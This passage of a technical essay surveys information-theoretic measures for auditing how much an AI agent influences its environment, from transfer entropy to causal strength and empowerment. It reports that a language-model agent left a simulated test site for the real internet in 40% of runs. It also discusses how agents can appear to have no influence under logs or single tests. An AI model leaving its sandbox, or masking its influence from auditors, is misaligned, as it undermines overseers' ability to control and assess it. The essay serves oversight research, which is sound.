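The random agent's score is 1 bit here instead of 0.5 because the observations include the weather, so the temperature reveals exactly how the coin fell. The agent's share is 100% even though half of the temperature's variance comes from the weather, because the law divides up only the information that agent and environment exchange, and no information flows from the weather to the random agent.

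The compensating agent gets 0% because, under the law, every response to the weather counts as information from the environment. It can raise its share to 34% by failing to compensate one hour in ten. If the weather strictly alternated between cold and warm, the information from the environment would disappear too, because the agent's next action would be predictable from its previous ones.

Abel and colleagues derive a trade-off from the law. They call the flow of information from observations to actions plasticity, and the flow from actions to observations empowerment, for which they usually take the maximum over the policies available to the agent. Over the same window, the sum of the two can't exceed a fixed limit. In their example, a mouse lives in a corridor of rooms, each with a light and a lever. In the leftmost room a coin flip sets the light and the lever does nothing, so the mouse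 keeps receiving new information but has no influence. The lever fully controls the light in the rightmost room, so the mouse learns nothing from the light beyond its own choice. This trade-off concerns channels of information. To keep a variable steady, an agent needs to be good at sensing and acting together, and neither flow measures that. Abel and colleagues also leave efficient estimation of their generalized quantity from data to future work.

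### Copying and combining

Transfer entropy can miss an influence even when no controller is involved. *Quantifying Causal Influences* (Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2013) discusses two processes that copy each other. For example, two shops might use pricing programs that each set today's price, high or low, to whatever the other shop charged yesterday, with a separate coin toss setting each shop's price on the first day. Shop B's price today then equals shop A's price yesterday, which equals B's price the day before that. B's last two prices are therefore enough to predict its next one perfectly, so A's prices add nothing to the prediction and the transfer entropy from A to B is 0 bits.

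Yet changing A's price on any day would change B's price on the next. Janzing and colleagues argue that a single copying link should have a strength of 1 bit, and they define a measure of causal strength that gives this value by calculating the effect of cutting the link. Directed information also gives 0, because it conditions on the whole past. But an analyst who used only one day of history would find a transfer entropy of 1 bit across many such pairs of shops, so the result depends on how much history the analyst chooses to include.

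James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2016) object in *Information Flows?* that transfer entropy can also credit one source with information that no single source holds. Their examples use exclusive-or, which gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they are the same. A lamp with a push button works this way, since each press turns it on if it was off and off if it was on. If an agent presses or doesn't press with equal chance, the lamp's old state alone doesn't help to predict the new one, but the old state and the press together determine it. The transfer entropy from agent to lamp is therefore 1 bit. But the press alone doesn't help either, so an analyst who started with the presses would credit the whole bit to the lamp's past.

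In the other example, two independent sources jointly determine a third variable, as when switches at the top and bottom of a staircase control the same lamp. If two agents set the switches at random, the transfer entropy from each agent to the lamp is 0, even though moving either switch always changes the light. If the analyst conditions on the other switch, the transfer entropy from each agent is 1 bit. The two values add up to 2 bits, which is more than the 1 bit in the lamp's state.

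| Case | Information from one source alone | With the other source known |
|---|---|---|
| Push button and the lamp's old state | 0 bits each | 1 bit each |
| Two stairway switches | 0 bits each | 1 bit each |

James and colleagues explain that conditioning on a variable removes the information that both sources provide redundantly but adds the information that they provide only in combination, called synergy. Conditioning is therefore not the same as subtracting the variable's contribution. One fix would be to count only the information unique to a source, but they note that there is no generally accepted way to measure that information. Directed information has the same weakness because it is essentially a sum of transfer entropies.

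The push button example is the less damaging of the two, because an agent that can see the lamp can set it however it likes. Assigning the agent the full bit is therefore a reasonable measure of its influence, though a poor basis for dividing credit. The stairway example is more serious for auditing, because two AI systems may jointly determine an outcome while each appears to have no effect on it when tested alone.

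Something similar happens when the effect of an action depends on a hidden condition. *When Dependence Disappears* gives the example of predators and prey whose relation reverses between two phases of an ecological cycle. If the phases are equally long, pooled data show almost no relation. Even inexact cancellation can hide the relation, because a weak enough relation can't be distinguished from none in a finite sample. Similarly, a vent that cools a building in winter and heats it in summer would seem to have little effect in a log that covered the whole year without recording the season.

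### Prediction is a different question from effect

*Differentiating information transfer and causal effect* (Lizier and Prokopenko, 2008) defends transfer entropy as a measure of how much knowing the source improves a prediction of the target. Measuring how much changing the source would change the target requires interventions or knowledge of the mechanism. On this reading, the zeros above are correct, because the heating log doesn't improve a temperature forecast for a building that is always at 20 degrees, and shop A's prices don't improve a forecast of shop B's.

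Lizier and Prokopenko show the difference in a cellular automaton, a row of on/off cells that all update at once, each based on its own state and its two neighbors' states. Under the rule they chose, most of the row repeats a regular background pattern, and small disturbances called gliders travel across it. With 16 steps of history, transfer entropy is almost zero in the background, where each cell's past predicts its future, and high at the gliders. Causal effect, measured using interventions, is about as large in the background as at the gliders, because changing a cell would change its neighbor in either place.

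Averaged over the whole automaton, the intervention-based measure gives 0.523 bits for the effect of a cell on its right-hand neighbor. Transfer entropy with 16 steps of the right-hand cell's history gives 0.080 bits, or 0.193 if the state of that cell's other neighbor is taken as known. When Lizier and Prokopenko kept the other neighbor's state but cut the history to the one step that directly affects the outcome, transfer entropy rose to 0.521, nearly equal to the intervention-based value. An analyst who wants to approximate a causal effect should therefore include all the other direct causes and only as much of the variable's own past as directly affects it, while one who wants to measure prediction should include as much of the past as possible.

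The approximation requires knowing the direct causes, which is often what the analyst is trying to find out. If the calculation leaves out a direct cause, transfer entropy can be positive even between variables that are too far apart to affect each other. Lizier and Prokopenko found positive transfer entropy between cells that were two apart, although influence can travel only one cell per step in this automaton. The positive value came from a correlation with the cell in between. Transfer entropy can also miss effects that require a rare combination of conditions. For example, if a short circuit causes a fire only when flammable material is nearby, transfer entropy can't reveal the danger from a log in which the two never occur together.

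This defence of the measure gives up the claim that matters most to an auditor, which is that it shows how much a system controls a variable. A company could truthfully report that its system's actions add nothing to a forecast of some variable, even if the system is what keeps that variable where it is.

### When logs are enough

The random agent chooses its actions by tossing a coin, so they share no causes with the temperature, they don't respond to it, and they vary in every kind of weather. When all three conditions hold, a log can replace an experiment. The 0.5 bits from this agent's log are therefore exactly what an experimenter would find by setting the actions at random.

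Confounding can produce high transfer entropy between variables that don't affect each other, as with the lobby lamp that changes color with the weather. If the lamp changes just before the temperature does, and the heating is idle, the transfer entropy from lamp to temperature is 1 bit, more than for any of the three agents. Adding the weather to both terms of the formula reduces it to 0, but this correction works only for common causes that someone has thought of and recorded. Runge points out that causal conclusions drawn from observations hold only relative to the variables included.

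The second condition, varied actions, fails for the perfectly compensating agent. It always heats in cold weather and never in warm weather, so its log doesn't show what happens when it acts differently in the same weather. Many deployed AI systems vary their actions more. Some choose partly at random to explore, and if an engineer logs the probability of each choice, a later auditor can learn most of what an experiment would show. Outages and skipped runs can also help if they happen for reasons unrelated to the variable.

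The third condition, no tight feedback, means that the agent must not correct the variable faster than the log records it. If it does, the auditor needs either a log with more frequent entries or a test that deliberately disturbs the variable to see whether the agent counteracts the change.

When a log has suitable gaps in the agent's activity, comparing the variance inside and outside those gaps may be better than computing bits. For the agent that idles at random in one hour out of ten, the temperature has a variance of 1 in idle hours and 0 in active hours. This comparison captures the full effect of the agent's actions, while transfer entropy computed from the same log reflects only its misses. It can't show what heating in a warm hour would do, because that never happened. It also depends on the idle hours being typical. If the agent had switched itself off only in calm weather, the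 temperature would have been steady in those hours too, and the auditor would have concluded that the agent made hardly any difference.

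## Measuring by setting the agent's actions

An auditor can find out what heating does in a warm hour by disconnecting the agent and turning on the heat during such an hour. If the auditor picks each action by coin toss, any relation that remains between action and temperature is an effect of the action, apart from chance.

### The average causal effect

The simplest way to report such an experiment is as a difference between two averages. For heating compared with cooling, the average causal effect is

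E(Y | do(A = 1)) − E(Y | do(A = −1)) = 1 − (−1) = 2 degrees,

where E stands for the average. The answer is 2 degrees whichever of the three agents normally runs the building, because none of them is connected during the test. With 100 hours of heating and 100 of cooling, the standard error is about 0.14 degrees, so little more than a week of testing is enough.

An experiment also avoids the misleading result in the log of the equipment that offsets only 90 per cent of each push. The hours of heating are 0.2 degrees cooler than the hours of cooling in that log, but 1.8 degrees warmer in the experiment.

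Sometimes an auditor can calculate the result of an experiment without running it. Lizier and Prokopenko describe a standard method, the back-door adjustment, which in the building is

p(y | do(a)) = Σ_d p(y | a, d) p(d).

Suppose an agent compensates in 90% of hours and does the opposite in the rest. In the hours when it cools, the temperature is right 90% of the time. The formula weights warm and cold hours equally and gives 50%, as an experiment would. But it needs every combination of weather and action to occur at least occasionally, so it can't be applied to the agent that always compensates.

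Janzing and colleagues point out that the average causal effect doesn't capture changes that leave the average the same. If opening a vent doubled both the warming and the cooling caused by the weather, the variance of the temperature would rise from 1 to 4, but the average would stay at 20 degrees, so the vent's average causal effect would be zero.

### Information flow

Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, propose a measure that does register the vent. Information flow is mutual information computed after an intervention has set the actions:

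F(A → Y) = Σ_a p(a) Σ_y p(y | do(a)) log₂ [p(y | do(a)) / p*(y)],

where p*(y) = Σ_a p(a) p(y | do(a)). The formula compares the temperatures that each action produces with the temperatures that all the actions produce on average. If a coin decides whether the vent is open, the flow from vent to temperature is 1 bit, because the temperature always reveals which way the coin fell.

If a coin decides between heating and cooling, the flow to the temperature is 0.5 bits. In half of the hours the building ends up at 20 degrees, which could result from heating in a cold hour or cooling in a warm one. In the other half, a reading of 18 or 22 degrees reveals the action. If the weather is held fixed, every reading reveals the action and the flow is 1 bit. The auditor can't set the weather, but analyzing warm and cold hours separately has the same effect here because the weather and the temperature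 have no common causes.

Ay and Polani note that holding a variable fixed can increase the flow, which doesn't happen with water, and connect the increase to synergy. Holding a variable fixed can also reduce the flow. If the agent heats an office and the warm air drifts into a corridor, holding the office at a constant temperature cuts off the flow from heater to corridor. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019) therefore treats the flow with nothing held fixed as a total effect, and the flow with an intermediate variable held fixed as a direct effect. An auditor who wants to know everything an agent does to a variable should hold outside disturbances fixed, but not the variables through which the agent acts.

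Information flow can distinguish systems that produce identical logs. If two shops start with different prices, one high and one low, and each keeps copying the other's, their record is the same as that of two shops that each alternate between high and low independently. The information flow between the shops is 1 bit in the first case and 0 in the second.

The result also depends on how the actions are chosen. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) explains that, in the formula, the actions follow the distribution they would have once the other variables have been set. If the compensating agent stays connected, setting the weather also determines its action. An action that can't vary carries no information, so the flow is 0 bits, whereas the same equipment gave 1 bit when the actions were chosen by coin flip.

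### Cutting the arrow

Janzing and colleagues avoid this zero by intervening on the arrow between two variables instead of on the variables themselves. They picture the arrow from action to temperature as a wire. An experimenter cuts the wire and feeds the loose end with an independent copy of the actions, drawn at random but with the same overall frequencies. The causal strength of the arrow is the divergence between the intact system and the cut one:

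C(A → Y) = Σ p(d, a, y) log₂ [p(y | d, a) / p_cut(y | d)],

where p_cut(y | d) = Σ_a′ p(y | d, a′) p(a′).

The compensating agent heats half the time and cools half the time, so the loose end receives heating or cooling at random with equal probability. In the intact system, the temperature is always right. After the cut, it is right only half the time in either kind of weather, so every hour contributes log₂(1 ÷ ½) = 1 bit. The arrow therefore has a strength of 1 bit, even though the temperature never varies before the cut.

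Their example is a vaccine that often fails in older people, who are also more eager to get it. Cutting the arrow from vaccination to infection means giving the same number of doses to people chosen at random. The causal strength measures how much this would change infections at each age, compared with letting people decide for themselves.

The definition satisfies five postulates:

- If an arrow has zero strength, the graph without it can still account for the data.
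- If one variable is the only cause of another and nothing else connects them, the strength of the arrow equals their mutual information.
- The strength depends only on how the effect responds to its direct causes and on how often each combination of those causes occurs.
- The strength is at least as large as the mutual information between cause and effect when the other direct causes are known.
- If a set of arrows has zero strength, so does every arrow in it.

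Janzing and colleagues use these postulates to reject the main alternatives, though they don't insist that every reasonable measure must satisfy them. Mutual information can be positive where there is no arrow, as with the lobby lamp. Conditioning on the weather fixes that, but it gives the compensating agent 0 bits because the weather already determines its action. Transfer entropy gives 0 bits for the shops that copy each other, but the second and third postulates together require 1 bit.

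Information flow fails in both versions. With the weather free, it gives the random agent 0.5 bits, but the fourth postulate requires at least 1. With the weather set, it gives the compensating agent 0 bits, although cutting that agent's wire would disrupt the temperature. This second version also violates the third postulate, because its value can depend on whether the weather drives the agent or the agent drives the weather, even if every combination of the two occurs equally often.

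The strengths of separate causal arrows don't sum to their combined strength, so they can't serve as shares. Under the compensating policy, the arrows from the agent and the weather each have a strength of 1 bit, but their combined strength is also 1 bit. Redundancy makes the separate strengths sum to less than the combined strength. If three controllers always send a boiler the same command and the boiler follows the majority, cutting any one wire doesn't change what the boiler does, but cutting all three does. Testing the controllers one at a time would therefore lead to the conclusion that none of them matters.

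To estimate causal strength from data, Janzing and colleagues fit an equation for the effect, shuffle the recorded values of the cause, and put them into the equation. For the compensating agent, the equation has to predict what heating does in a warm hour, so somebody has to run the heating in a warm hour or know the equipment well enough to predict the result.

### One variable and one situation at a time

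A robot arm can move a cup only when the cup is within reach, so an average over the whole day says little about any particular moment. Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius, in *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, define a measure for each variable j in each situation s, which they call causal action influence:

C_j(s) = I(S′_j; A | S = s),

where S′_j is the variable's next value. It is the average divergence between the next values that follow a particular action and those that follow actions in general. In the building, the situation includes the weather, so the influence on the temperature is 1 bit if a coin chooses between heating and cooling. It falls to 0 when the boiler breaks down. If the choice of actions ignores the situation, averaging this measure over all situations gives the causal strength of Janzing and colleagues.

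Nobody can put a robot arm in exactly the same situation hundreds of times, so Seitzer and colleagues train a neural network to predict the object's next position. For any situation and action, the network outputs the mean and variance of a bell-shaped distribution over that position. The program then draws 64 actions at random, uses the network to predict the outcome of each, and averages how far each predicted distribution lies from the mixture of all 64. If the result exceeds a threshold, the program classifies the arm as able to influence the object. The network's predictions are reliable only for actions like those in its training data, so the training policy has to try a wide range of actions.

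In a simulated task of picking up an object, the researchers compared these scores with an estimate of whether the object was within the arm's reach. Given one moment with influence and one without, the score ranked them correctly 97% of the time. The figure for a record of physical contact was 79%, partly because the arm doesn't always touch an object it can reach. A method based on the attention weights of a transformer, another kind of neural network, did no better than chance, at 46%.

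Detection was harder when the arm moved at random and could influence the object in only 3.3% of moments, compared with 45.3% in the main test. The measure also missed some moments when the arm hovered near the object. Seitzer and colleagues attribute such errors to the learned model, and say that neural networks sometimes fail to pick up the relation between actions and objects. A low score may therefore result from a poor model even when the agent can influence the object. The method also assumes that the program can observe the whole situation and that someone has already divided it into variables.

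The researchers also used the measure to train agents. Within 2,000 practice episodes, an arm rewarded only for having influence learned to grasp the object, lift it and hold it in the air. When they added influence as a bonus to the ordinary reward, the arm reached a 60% success rate four times as fast as without it.

The measure doesn't show which action had an effect. An arm that moves away from a nearby object still has influence over it, because a different movement would have touched the object.

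### Sorting variables by whether the agent can affect them

An auditor of a complicated system may not know which variables to examine. Testing whether the agent's actions affect each one produces a list of candidates.

Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018), in *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, look for exogenous variables, which the agent can't affect even indirectly. They divide the state of the world into an exogenous part x and a remainder e, so that

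p(e′, x′ | e, x, a) = p(x′ | x) p(e′ | e, x, a).

The next value of x depends only on its present value, while the next value of e can depend on everything. For instance, the weather can affect the room, but neither the room nor the heating can affect the weather.

Their algorithms search for combinations of the measured quantities whose next values are unrelated to the actions and to the rest of the state, once their present values are known. One algorithm looks for the whole exogenous part at once, and a faster one adds one combination at a time. Both test for partial correlation, which is much easier to compute than mutual information but can miss nonlinear relations. They might therefore treat a variable as exogenous if it responds equally to strong heating and strong cooling.

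The researchers tried this on a simulator built from five days of hourly data from a mobile network with 105 cells. The agent adjusted the signal level at which phones may switch frequency bands, and its reward depended on how many users had slow connections. That number depends largely on how many people are using their phones, which the agent can't change. When the researchers subtracted the part of the reward that the exogenous variables predicted, the agent finished learning in 165 steps. An agent trained on the full reward had made 73% of the improvement by then and needed another 90 steps.

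In a smaller test with synthetic data, the algorithms found exogenous structure that the researchers had unknowingly put there. But the data have to come from an agent that explores. In a log from the compensating agent, the temperature would look exogenous too, because only the thermometer's small errors would vary, and the heating has no effect on them.

In *Causal Action Influence Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, Armengol Urpí, Bagatella and colleagues (2024) reclassify the variables at every moment, counting an object as uncontrollable when its causal action influence is below a threshold. The program can then swap uncontrollable objects between recordings to create new training examples. For example, if a cabinet was open in every recording of a robot opening a microwave but closed in the recordings of another task, the program can create examples in which the robot opens the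 microwave while the cabinet is closed.

In kitchen arrangements it had not seen before, the robot succeeded 81% of the time at moving a kettle and 75% of the time at opening the microwave. The best competing method reached 18% and 7%. The robot still failed almost completely at two of the six tasks, which the researchers attributed to a lack of suitable demonstrations. These results measure how well the robot learned, so they support the sorting only indirectly.

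This sorting assumes that objects rarely affect one another. The assumption is reasonable for kettles and cabinets, but the sorting would misclassify the corridor temperature if the agent heated only the adjoining office. An auditor who suspects indirect effects should measure over a longer period or use the stricter definition of Dietterich and colleagues.

### Which actions to try

Every measure in bits depends on how often the auditor tries each action. With the same equipment and fixed weather, the building scores 1 bit if the auditor chooses between heating and cooling by coin flip, and 1.58 bits if doing nothing is an equally likely third option.

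The difference is greatest for actions that are rare and powerful. Suppose an agent can shut down the heating plant, which lowers the temperature by five degrees, but does so in one hour in a thousand and otherwise does nothing. Its usual actions carry 0.011 bits per hour to the temperature. If the auditor tries the shutdown half the time, the flow is 1 bit per hour.

Seitzer and colleagues give every action the same probability. They prove that if the variable depends on the action under one distribution that gives every action some chance, it does under all such distributions. The size of the score still depends on which distribution is used. Janzing and colleagues prefer the usual frequencies, because they want to measure the influence that a variable actually has, and because the effects of rare actions are hard to assess from sparse data. The highest score that any distribution could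 give is the channel's capacity, which can itself serve as a measure.

Giving each action an equal chance can also exaggerate the agent's influence. *Miss Tools and Mr Fruit* (Bouchacourt and Baroni, 2019) studied pairs of neural networks that had to choose the better of two tools for a fruit. One network saw the fruit and the other saw the tools, and they took turns sending one of ten symbols. The paper measured the effect of a message by comparing the listener's next move with its average response to symbols drawn with equal probability.

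Average effects ranged from 1.8 to 5.0 when the networks could communicate. When the researchers replaced every message with the same dummy symbol, the scores still ranged from 0.03 to 0.14. Listeners in those games only ever received the dummy symbol during play, so the test measured their responses to messages they would never have received. With a threshold of 0.1, between 1% and 5% of the games with dummy messages still counted as two-way communication, compared with 78% to 89% of the games with real ones. An auditor can set a threshold in the same way, by cutting a system's connection to the variable and then running the test.

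The meaning of "equal chances" also depends on how someone lists the actions. If the heating system has two identical heating buttons and one cooling button, pressing each button equally often gives 0.92 bits instead of 1. The problem is much worse for an agent built on a language model, because almost all of its possible outputs are gibberish. For such an agent, the auditor has to list plausible actions, such as the commands its tools accept, and publish the list with the result.

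Giving every action an equal chance is better for deciding what access an agent should have, because a shutdown command matters even if the agent has never used it. If the aim is to report what a system has been doing, it is better to use the agent's usual action frequencies. An auditor comparing two versions of an agent needs to use the same distribution for both, or they may mistake a change in the test for a change in influence.

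### Why the three agents score alike

When the auditor chooses the actions, the idle, random and compensating agents all get the same score, because the test measures the heating equipment and not the agent. Using each agent's own action frequencies separates them only partly:

| Who chooses the actions | Information flow, weather free | Information flow, weather set | Causal strength |
|---|---|---|---|
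| Auditor, by coin | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Idle agent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random agent | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Compensating agent | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

No column ranks the compensating agent first. Causal strength distinguishes it from the idle agent but not from the random one.

A theorem of Janzing and colleagues helps a little by splitting causal strength into two parts. The first is the mutual information between action and temperature when the weather is known, and the second is how much the cut changes the temperatures in each kind of weather. The random agent's 1 bit is all in the first part, since its actions are unrelated to the weather and new coin flips would give the same distribution of temperatures in each kind of weather. The compensating agent's actions work only in hours with the right weather, so its 1 bit is all in the second part.

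Even so, a faulty agent that heated in warm hours and cooled in cold ones would have the same split as the compensating agent. Bits measure how different two sets of temperatures are, not which set is closer to 20 degrees. The variance is more useful here. Cutting the connection raises it from 0 to 2 for the compensating agent, lowers it from 4 to 2 for the faulty one, and doesn't change it for the random and idle agents. An auditor who cuts the connection should therefore report the temperatures as well as the score.

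These measures can also rule agents out. *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026) argues that regulation requires information to pass along the causal pathways involved, provided that disturbances are unpredictable, call for different responses and can't reach the output by another route. For an agent to hold the building's temperature steady, the weather must affect its actions, and its actions must affect the temperature. If none of an agent's available actions affects a variable in any situation, the auditor can conclude that the agent isn't steering it. The test has to include situations with backup systems switched off, since a backup thermostat that corrected every change would make the agent's heating look as if it had no effect.

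## Measuring what the agent could do: empowerment

The idle agent leaves the temperature alone, but it has working equipment and could start heating at any moment. Someone deciding whether to connect an agent to the controls needs to know how much it could do with them. The usual measure of this is empowerment.

### Capacity as a measure of potential

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), treat an agent's actions as the input to a communication channel and a later reading of its sensors as the output. They define empowerment as the capacity of this channel:

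E = max I(A; S), over all p(a),

where A is a sequence of n actions, S is the sensor reading after the last one, and p(a) is the probability of choosing each sequence. In the terms of the previous section, empowerment is the largest information flow that any mix of actions could produce.

Klyubin and colleagues describe empowerment as the agent's potential to change the world, which generally differs from the change it actually makes. An agent with a hundred actions that all lead to the same reading has no empowerment. An agent that can reliably bring about either of two readings has 1 bit of empowerment, even if it never acts.

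When every action has a single certain result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different results. If the weather is known, the building's three actions lead to three different temperatures, so empowerment is log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits. If the weather is unknown, the action can't be determined from a reading of 20 degrees, and empowerment falls to log₂(1 + √2) = 1.27 bits. Both figures apply to all three agents because they have the same equipment.

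### Finding the maximum

When the results of actions are uncertain, the analyst has to search for the best mix of actions. The standard method is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, set out for this purpose. It starts from a table of p(y | a), the probability of each result after each action, and has five steps:

1. Give every action the same probability. Other starting values also work, but an action that starts at zero stays there.
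2. Calculate how often each result would then occur: q(y) = Σ_a p(a) p(y | a).
3. For each action, calculate how far its results diverge from that average: d(a) = Σ_y p(y | a) log₂ [p(y | a) / q(y)].
4. Multiply each action's probability by 2 to the power d(a), then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop when the estimate Σ_a p(a) d(a) no longer changes.

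For the building with unknown weather, the first round looks like this:

| Action | Starting probability | d(a) | Probability × 2^d(a) | New probability | New d(a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cool | 0.333 | 1.08 | 0.707 | 0.293 | 1.27 |
| Do nothing | 0.333 | 1.58 | 1.000 | 0.414 | 1.27 |
| Heat | 0.333 | 1.08 | 0.707 | 0.293 | 1.27 |

Doing nothing gains probability because it leads to 19 or 21 degrees, which the other actions never produce. The estimate rises from 1.25 to 1.27 bits. All three actions then have the same d(a), so the search stops. Most problems take many rounds. The largest d(a) is never below the true capacity, so the gap between it and the current estimate is the most the estimate could be off by.

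The resulting mix of actions is only a way to measure the equipment. An agent that followed it would heat and cool at random and miss 20 degrees about 71% of the time.

### Acting blind and acting on what one sees

Capacity never falls when the agent learns more about the state of the world. For the lamp with a push button, it rises from 0 bits to 1 if the agent can see whether the lamp is on. An auditor who averaged over the lamp's states before calculating capacity would therefore report no empowerment for an agent that fully controls the lamp.

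Empowerment over a sequence of n actions can be open-loop or closed-loop. In the open-loop version, which Klyubin and colleagues used, the agent fixes all n actions in advance, while in the closed-loop version it can adjust each action to what it has observed so far. *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (Lucas and Precup, 2026) traces the closed-loop version to a 2011 thesis by Philippe Capdepuy, who replaced mutual information with directed information.

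*To Feed or Not to Feed Back* (2010) cites Shannon's proof that feedback can't raise the capacity of a memoryless channel, in which earlier uses don't affect later ones. It also cites a channel with memory whose capacity is higher with feedback. The building is memoryless, so reading the last hour's temperature gives the agent no extra capacity for the next hour.

Suppose instead that the building kept all its heat and that the agent couldn't predict the weather. If the agent planned 24 hours of actions in advance, it couldn't correct for the weather, and the final temperature would have a standard deviation of 4.9 degrees. If it read the thermometer every hour, it could undo each push from the weather an hour later. Only the last push would remain, with a standard deviation of 1 degree. The agent could therefore aim at final temperatures much more precisely, and its closed-loop capacity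 would be higher.

Seeing the weather before acting does help in the original building. The agent then has three plans whose results never overlap: oppose the weather and get 20 degrees, do nothing and end up one degree off, or reinforce the weather and end up two degrees off. An observer who didn't know the weather could tell from the temperature which plan the agent had followed, so the capacity is the full 1.58 bits. Holding the temperature at 20 degrees, which got 0 bits in the log, counts here as one of the three things the agent can do.

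Salge and colleagues expected the open-loop and closed-loop versions to differ little in most settings, and the open-loop version is much easier to compute. But its value can never exceed the closed-loop value, so an auditor who needs an upper limit for an agent that reacts to what it sees should use the closed-loop version.

### Which readings count

Empowerment measures how much an agent can influence its own sensor, so its value depends on what the sensor registers. Klyubin and colleagues put an agent on a grid where it could reach 61 cells in five moves, which gave it an empowerment of 5.93 bits. Adding a box the agent could push raised this to as much as 7.79 bits near the box, because the agent could now also change the box's position. When the agent sensed only its own position, empowerment stayed at 5.93 bits everywhere, although the agent could push the box just as well.

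By this definition, a recommender that never records its users' moods has no empowerment over those moods. That may be reasonable in a theory of what motivates an agent, but it would be a serious gap in an audit. The auditor should therefore use their own measurement of the target variable as the channel's output, whether or not the agent can observe that variable.

The capacity also depends on how precise that measurement is. Suppose the heating could change the temperature by any amount between −1 and +1 degrees. A thermometer that reads tenths of a degree would distinguish 21 results, or 4.39 bits, and one that reads hundredths would distinguish 201, or 7.65 bits. A perfect thermometer would make the capacity infinite. For this reason, the model in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) adds noise to the sensor, and it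 also limits how strongly each agent can act.

Shah and colleagues mainly study groups of agents. They treat the actions of all the other agents as noise in each agent's channel, and repeatedly recalculate each agent's best mix of actions until no agent can gain by changing its own. In the building, a second agent that heated or cooled by coin flip would reduce the first agent's capacity from 1.58 to 1.27 bits even in known weather, the same reduction that unknown weather causes. An agent's measured capacity can therefore rise when somebody switches off another agent.

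### An estimate for language-model agents

Nobody can list everything a language-model agent might write and try each item repeatedly. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, work from recorded text instead, using a method they call EELMA. Its target is what they call effective empowerment, the average of

I(action; later state | current state)

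over the situations in which the agent finds itself. The later state is a random number of steps ahead, with nearer steps more likely.

This formula takes no maximum. It uses the actions the agent chose, so EELMA measures the influence of the policy in use, not the agent's capacity. Song and colleagues calculated the maximum separately for simple games, using the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, and found that agents fell further below it as the games became more complex. In the building, if the current state includes the weather, the random agent would score 1 bit and the other two agents 0, although all three have a capacity of 1.58 bits.

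To get a number from text, EELMA turns observations and actions into vectors. Neural networks then learn to distinguish the observation that came next from observations in other runs, once using only the current observation and once using the action too. The average difference between the two scores estimates how many bits of information the action adds. Because the vectors reflect meaning, two descriptions of the same position count as roughly the same state.

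Song and colleagues first tested the method on text versions of a grid game and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where they could also estimate effective empowerment by counting. The rank correlation between the two sets of estimates ranged from 0.80 to 0.94. When they removed the instruction to reason before acting, effective empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid game and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the puzzle.

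They then compared four models, including GPT-4o and o3, on WebArena, a set of simulated websites. On three of the four kinds of site, effective empowerment had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.94 with a measure of task success that gives more credit for quick solutions. On the shopping site the two were unrelated, perhaps because those tasks depended more on reasoning about prices than on navigating the site. Over all 16 combinations of model and site, the correlation was only 0.39, below the 0.5 or so needed for significance at the 5% level in a sample that small. In τ-bench, which simulates customer service, the correlation was 0.71 over six combinations, which are also too few to rule out chance.

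The failures are more useful to an auditor than these averages. Qwen2.5-32B did badly on the simulated Reddit but had a fairly high empowerment score, because in 40% of its runs it left the test site for the real internet. In the retail part of τ-bench, where every model failed at least 93% of the tasks, the smaller models scored higher because they made up invalid commands that produced many different error messages. The score alone doesn't distinguish the first case, which is a kind of influence an auditor would want to find, from the second, which is hardly influence at all.

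In another test, the agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page before it could administer a shop. GPT-4o managed this in 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid login details scored 0.27 bits on average, and invalid ones −0.09. True mutual information can't be negative, so the second figure gives a rough idea of the estimation error. Still, no one had told the program that logging in mattered, and such a monitor could point an auditor to the moments when an agent gains access to something.

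### Power as the ability to reach goals

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, argue that capacity misses what people usually mean by power, which is being able to get what one wants. Their subject is the power of people who live with AI systems, and they want such systems to protect it. They define a person's individual power as

I = log₂ Σ_g C(g)^ζ,

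where the sum runs over all the goals the person might have, and C(g) is the probability that the person would reach goal g if they tried, reduced for delay. Someone who can reach any one of k goals for certain has log₂ k bits of power.

Heitzig and Potham derive this form from a list of conditions. Relabeling the goals shouldn't change a person's power, for example, and neither should adding a goal the person can't reach. Reliability should also count, so a choice between two certain outcomes should give more power than a choice between two coin tosses. This last condition requires ζ to be greater than 1, and they favor 2.

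Suppose the possible goals in the building are the five temperatures from 18 to 22 degrees, with no reduction for delay. Someone at the controls who sees the weather can always get 20 degrees and can get each of the other temperatures half the time. With ζ = 2, their power is log₂(1 + 4 × ¼) = 1 bit. Someone who doesn't see the weather has at best an even chance of getting any of the five, so their power is log₂(5 × ¼) = 0.32 bits. Seeing the weather roughly triples the person's power but raises the capacity by only about a quarter, from 1.27 to 1.58 bits.

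The measure also shows how the agent affects the manager's power. If the agent holds 20 degrees whatever the manager asks for, the manager can reach only one goal and has log₂ 1 = 0 bits. If the agent does its best to produce any temperature the manager requests, the manager has 1 bit. The heating equipment has the same capacity in both cases.

Unlike capacity, individual power accounts for human error. An assistant that maximized a person's capacity would offer as many options as possible. Heitzig and Potham show that one maximizing individual power would offer only about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) options, where β describes how reliably the person picks the option they want. For someone who picks correctly between two options 95% of the time, β is about 3, so with ζ = 2 the assistant would offer about 19 options.

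Reliability may not deserve this much weight. In *Testing an Integrative Framework for the Sense of Control* (Modirshanechi, Dayan and Schulz, 2025), 71 people repeatedly chose which of two virtual rooms they would rather be in when a gold coin appeared at a random place. A formula with a similar exponent best explained the choices of 50 of them. Two thirds of those 50 had an exponent below 1, so they preferred many places they might reach to a few they could be sure of reaching. Another 17 simply counted the available actions. Heitzig and Potham's condition therefore fits a minority of the participants, though there may be good reasons to make a safety measure more cautious than they were.

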